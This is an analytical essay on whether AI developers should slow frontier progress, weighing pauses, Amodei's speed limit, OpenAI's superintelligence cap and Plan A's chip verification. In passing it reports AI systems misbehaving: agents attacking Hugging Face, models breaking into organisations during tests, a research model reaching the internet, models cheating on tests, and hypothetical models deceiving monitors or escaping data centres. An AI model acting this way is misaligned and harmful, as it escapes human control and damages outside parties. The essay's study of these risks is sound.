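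In his November essay, Amodei adds an argument about influence, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such messages.

Joe Benton, who had left one of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote in September that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) quotes him as saying that if the companies stop, less conscientious people take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

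A careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe by staying in the race only if its chance of winning lowers the risk more than its presence raises it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 30% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 20% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk is 25%, five points lower than if it drops out. But if its presence makes everyone hurry, and that adds five points to the risk whichever company wins, the overall risk is 30% whether it stays or drops out.

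Anthropic can therefore justify staying only if it is more careful than the company that would take its place, which would probably be OpenAI rather than xAI or DeepSeek. In July, the Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic only slightly above OpenAI. OpenAI's best model also cheated less than Anthropic's in tests by Gray Swan, which has a tie to OpenAI. On this evidence, the gap between the two companies is small.

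Anthropic also has to use its lead for safety. Amodei's best example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he wrote in October that the delay had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is a real sacrifice, but a company can give up a lead only once, and American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

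The condition about the race is the hardest to meet. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz picks up this point because it means Anthropic could improve its competitors' behavior from second place. Other critics think Anthropic's example does harm whatever its position in the race. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025), the commentator Liron Shapira complains that a company building AI while warning about it "makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

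So the argument supports staying close to the frontier much better than it supports leading. A company a few months behind can still study powerful models and recruit good people, and its next release doesn't set the target others have to beat.

### What the companies have held back

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. When the company rewrote the policy, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has rarely had such a lead, because OpenAI has been either close behind or ahead. According to the blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog said Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would never slow down.

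The companies have still held back a good deal of work since the summer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the August pauses listed in this table.

| 2026 | What the company held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
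| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI halted frontier training until 1 October | A research model had reached the internet |
| September | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests |
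| November | Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January | No incident, according to Amodei |

Anthropic's November delay stands out because nothing had gone wrong. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* quotes Amodei as saying that the company made the decision "proactively". The delay is also the hardest to check. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready. The blog still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus filed on 26 October, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

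The delay is short given the pace that worries Amodei. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, it could stop all progress for six weeks and still advance as much in a year as it used to in about 21 months. Reassigning staff may matter more than the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others will follow, including leaders of capabilities work.

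Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. This protects the public from misuse but does little to slow automated research. Global News mentions that Anthropic also decided to delay the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which affects such research more directly.

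### What one company can gain by stopping

OpenAI's summer pauses were mostly for repairs. A company whose agents have just escaped should stop running them until it has fixed the vulnerability they used, whatever its competitors are doing, because the harm comes from its own computers.

If a company that is three months ahead stops for a year to delay superintelligence, the delay is at most about three months, because the next company then reaches the same point. If the two companies are level, there is almost no delay. The pause could still achieve more indirectly, by persuading a government to act or by depriving competitors of a model to imitate, but both effects are speculative.

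Some people would stop even if other developers continued. A doctor may refuse to take part in an execution even though another doctor will replace her, and an engineer may refuse to build superintelligence for the same reason. Amodei partly agrees, saying that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how the company would discover this. To make the promise useful, Anthropic could write down now which results would convince it to stop, such as a model that kept deceiving its monitors after several attempts to retrain it.

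### Amodei's speed limit

In September, Amodei argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it for alignment. Part of his reason, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, is that today's models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, which suggests that researchers already have plenty to study but need more time. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the essay.

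His November essay proposes requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build later frontier models. The company could use the model for safety work immediately, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

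During the wait, researchers go on using the older model, so they lose only the difference between the two. If the new model would make research k times as fast as the old one does, a wait of w days sets the company back by

w × (1 − 1/k)

days.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Lost to a 14-day wait | Lost to a 60-day wait | Lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
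| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule therefore barely slows a company while each model helps only slightly more than the last, but slows it much more once self-improvement takes off. That is a good design for a company unsure how close the takeoff is. But if a model could design its successor overnight, a 14-day wait would still allow 26 generations a year, far more than people could study, while a 90-day wait would allow four. Anthropic's wait is much too short for the situation Amodei fears, though he says the company may lengthen it.

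Companies could also get round the rule by releasing a series of slightly better models, none "much more capable" than the one before, or by labelling their research as safety work. A tool that finds faults in training code, for example, makes a model both safer and easier to improve. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides whether its projects count as safety work.

### OpenAI's proposed limit on superintelligence

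In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that stopping AGI forever was neither possible nor desirable. Three months later, OpenAI suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how much frontier AI improves each year.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limit would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and companies would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Altman admitted on X that this wasn't a natural position for him, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

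Amodei wants time to learn how to align AI. Altman and Brockman argue instead that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, solving alignment would not remove the need for a limit.

To measure progress, OpenAI favours perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recently put forward. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* links the proposal to his essay of 22 November. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. If the words that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

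perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Models can keep improving on this measure long after they have passed every exam, and a company can measure it at the end of pretraining, before putting the model to work. Comparing different companies' models would require a shared text that no company had trained on and a common way of dividing it into words.

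But perplexity misses much of what reinforcement learning adds, and reinforcement learning has driven a lot of the recent progress. Two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in how well they run a two-day hacking operation. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, which helps, but its assessment would then depend heavily on them.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. Redwood Research found in 2022 that people were worse at predicting the next word than even quite small language models. By that measure, AI passed people years ago, and no loss of control followed. Perplexity could show how fast models are improving, but we would need another way to measure how much smarter they are than people.

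OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that the company doesn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal commits OpenAI to very little until someone settles those questions.

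### Calls to stop, and Plan A

Many people close to the companies want more than this. According to Constantin, OpenAI's proposal builds on earlier calls, including a July letter from 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other firms. Christiano called in November for a pause in development. Because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, his call is harder for OpenAI to dismiss than most outside criticism.

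Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go furthest in calling for a stop. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. They want an international ban, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024. If they are right, the case for staying at the frontier fails, because superintelligence would be just as deadly if a careful developer built it first. Their argument depends on great confidence that no available method would make superintelligence safe. Amodei's depends on nearly the opposite belief, and he hasn't given much evidence for it either.

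The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July, is the most detailed proposal for slowing down together. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, summarises it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China don't trust each other, so the plan tries to make cheating visible:

1. Both governments control the sale of new AI chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories can make.
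2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. The group thinks they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.

Companies would keep training and selling AI in these data centres, under a ceiling on capability that both countries raised together. The ceiling would stop rising in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the greatest human experts. Millions or billions of these AIs would then work on alignment inside data centres built to hold them even if they tried to escape. Around 2040, if people were very sure of the result, they would give aligned AI the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons but keep control of ordinary policy.

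Plan A also treats going too slowly as a danger. Arms treaties break down, and the Iran nuclear deal lasted barely two years. The hidden 1.5% of chips are another risk. A training run that takes three months on all of a country's chips would take nearly 17 years on 1.5% of them, but less than three years if the hidden project's software became three times as efficient every year. The group estimates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but that estimate holds only if software improves much more slowly than it does now.

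The plan describes a desirable outcome rather than a predicted one, because it simply assumes that America makes only good choices, while China acts in its own interest. China might agree to the plan, since it is behind and would benefit from an enforced tie. Timing looks like a bigger problem, because the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one to two years to develop. A project started now would finish between the end of 2027 and the end of 2028. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, companies would have to slow down before anyone could verify that they were doing so.

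### Objections to slowing down

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". This is a good argument only if the winner can control its AI, because America gains nothing from being the first to build an AI that escapes control.

Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Companies can hold back a faulty model by themselves, but they would still be under pressure to fix it quickly, and the pace of the whole field wouldn't change much. Huang objects to the secrecy of the cautious companies. He told reporters in Paris in 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and that safe development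 happens in the open. Nvidia would also lose a lot of chip sales in a slowdown.

The objection about China is stronger. In November, the Associated Press reported Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If American companies slowed to half speed while Chinese companies kept going at the old pace, China would catch up in 12 to 24 months, and the slowdown would have delayed American progress by 6 to 12 months. That delay equals the initial lead, however sharply American companies slow down. Amodei wants an extra year or two, so his plan requires China to slow down as well.

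He would bring this about partly by putting pressure on China. Among his measures, the Indian Express lists restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the output of someone else's). Chinese companies learn a lot from American models, so slower progress at the American frontier might slow them too. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would advance the frontier far by itself. But pressure makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

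Delay would also mean more deaths if AI is as useful as its developers expect. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If transformative AI would prevent a third of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to 20 million more deaths, or about 0.25% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. Someone who puts that chance at 10% and thinks an extra year of safety work would cut it by a tenth should accept the delay, while someone who puts it at 0.1% should not, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by too little.

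Narayanan and Kapoor belong roughly to the second group. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, for instance by increasing inequality. They would rather make society more resilient and reduce the uncertainty. Their objection is a strong one against a permanent ban but much weaker against a 90-day wait, which would do little harm if self-improvement never takes off.

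Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", which combines two separate objections. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, then he and the people calling for a pause mainly disagree about diplomacy, and Anthropic could help by working on verification. If he wouldn't, they disagree about the value of AI or the size of the danger, and a treaty with China wouldn't change his mind.

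### What an agreement to pace would need

Companies and governments would first have to choose what to limit.

| Quantity | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used for training | Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity | Better software keeps raising capability under the same cap |
| Scores on tests of dangerous abilities | They are closest to what people fear | Models outgrow the tests, and companies can train for them |
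| Perplexity | Companies can measure it early | It misses much of what later training adds |
| Time between a model and its use in building the next | The rule is simple and needs few tests | Someone inside the company has to see how staff use the model |

A cap on computing power slows progress less as AI speeds up research. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power and efficiency each grow threefold, so freezing computing power would halve the pace. In a year at double the pace, the total gain is 81-fold instead of ninefold. If computing power still grows only threefold that year, freezing it would remove a quarter of the progress. The freeze would slow progress somewhat more in practice, because researchers also need chips for experiments. Amodei prefers capability thresholds set by an expert agency, though Diario TI notes that he proposes no values.

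Each company would then need to know that the others were complying. OpenAI complains that it now makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Embedded evaluators are the obvious people to check, but Mowshowitz reports that, to protect their intellectual property, the companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised. Before anyone could rely on evaluators to enforce a 60-day wait, they would need more access, enough to see which model a research team was using on a given day and why.

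American competition law is another obstacle. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, they would be rivals restricting what they sell, as a cartel does. The agreement might be illegal even if it were meant to improve safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings. According to the Associated Press, Amodei therefore wants the government to consider waivers that would let AI companies set safety standards together.

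The Trump administration has shown little interest in a slowdown, and Congress could take many months to pass a new exemption from competition law. But competition law restricts agreements between companies far more than it restricts a company's independent decisions. Anthropic needed no waiver for its 14-day rule, and OpenAI could adopt a longer one at any time.
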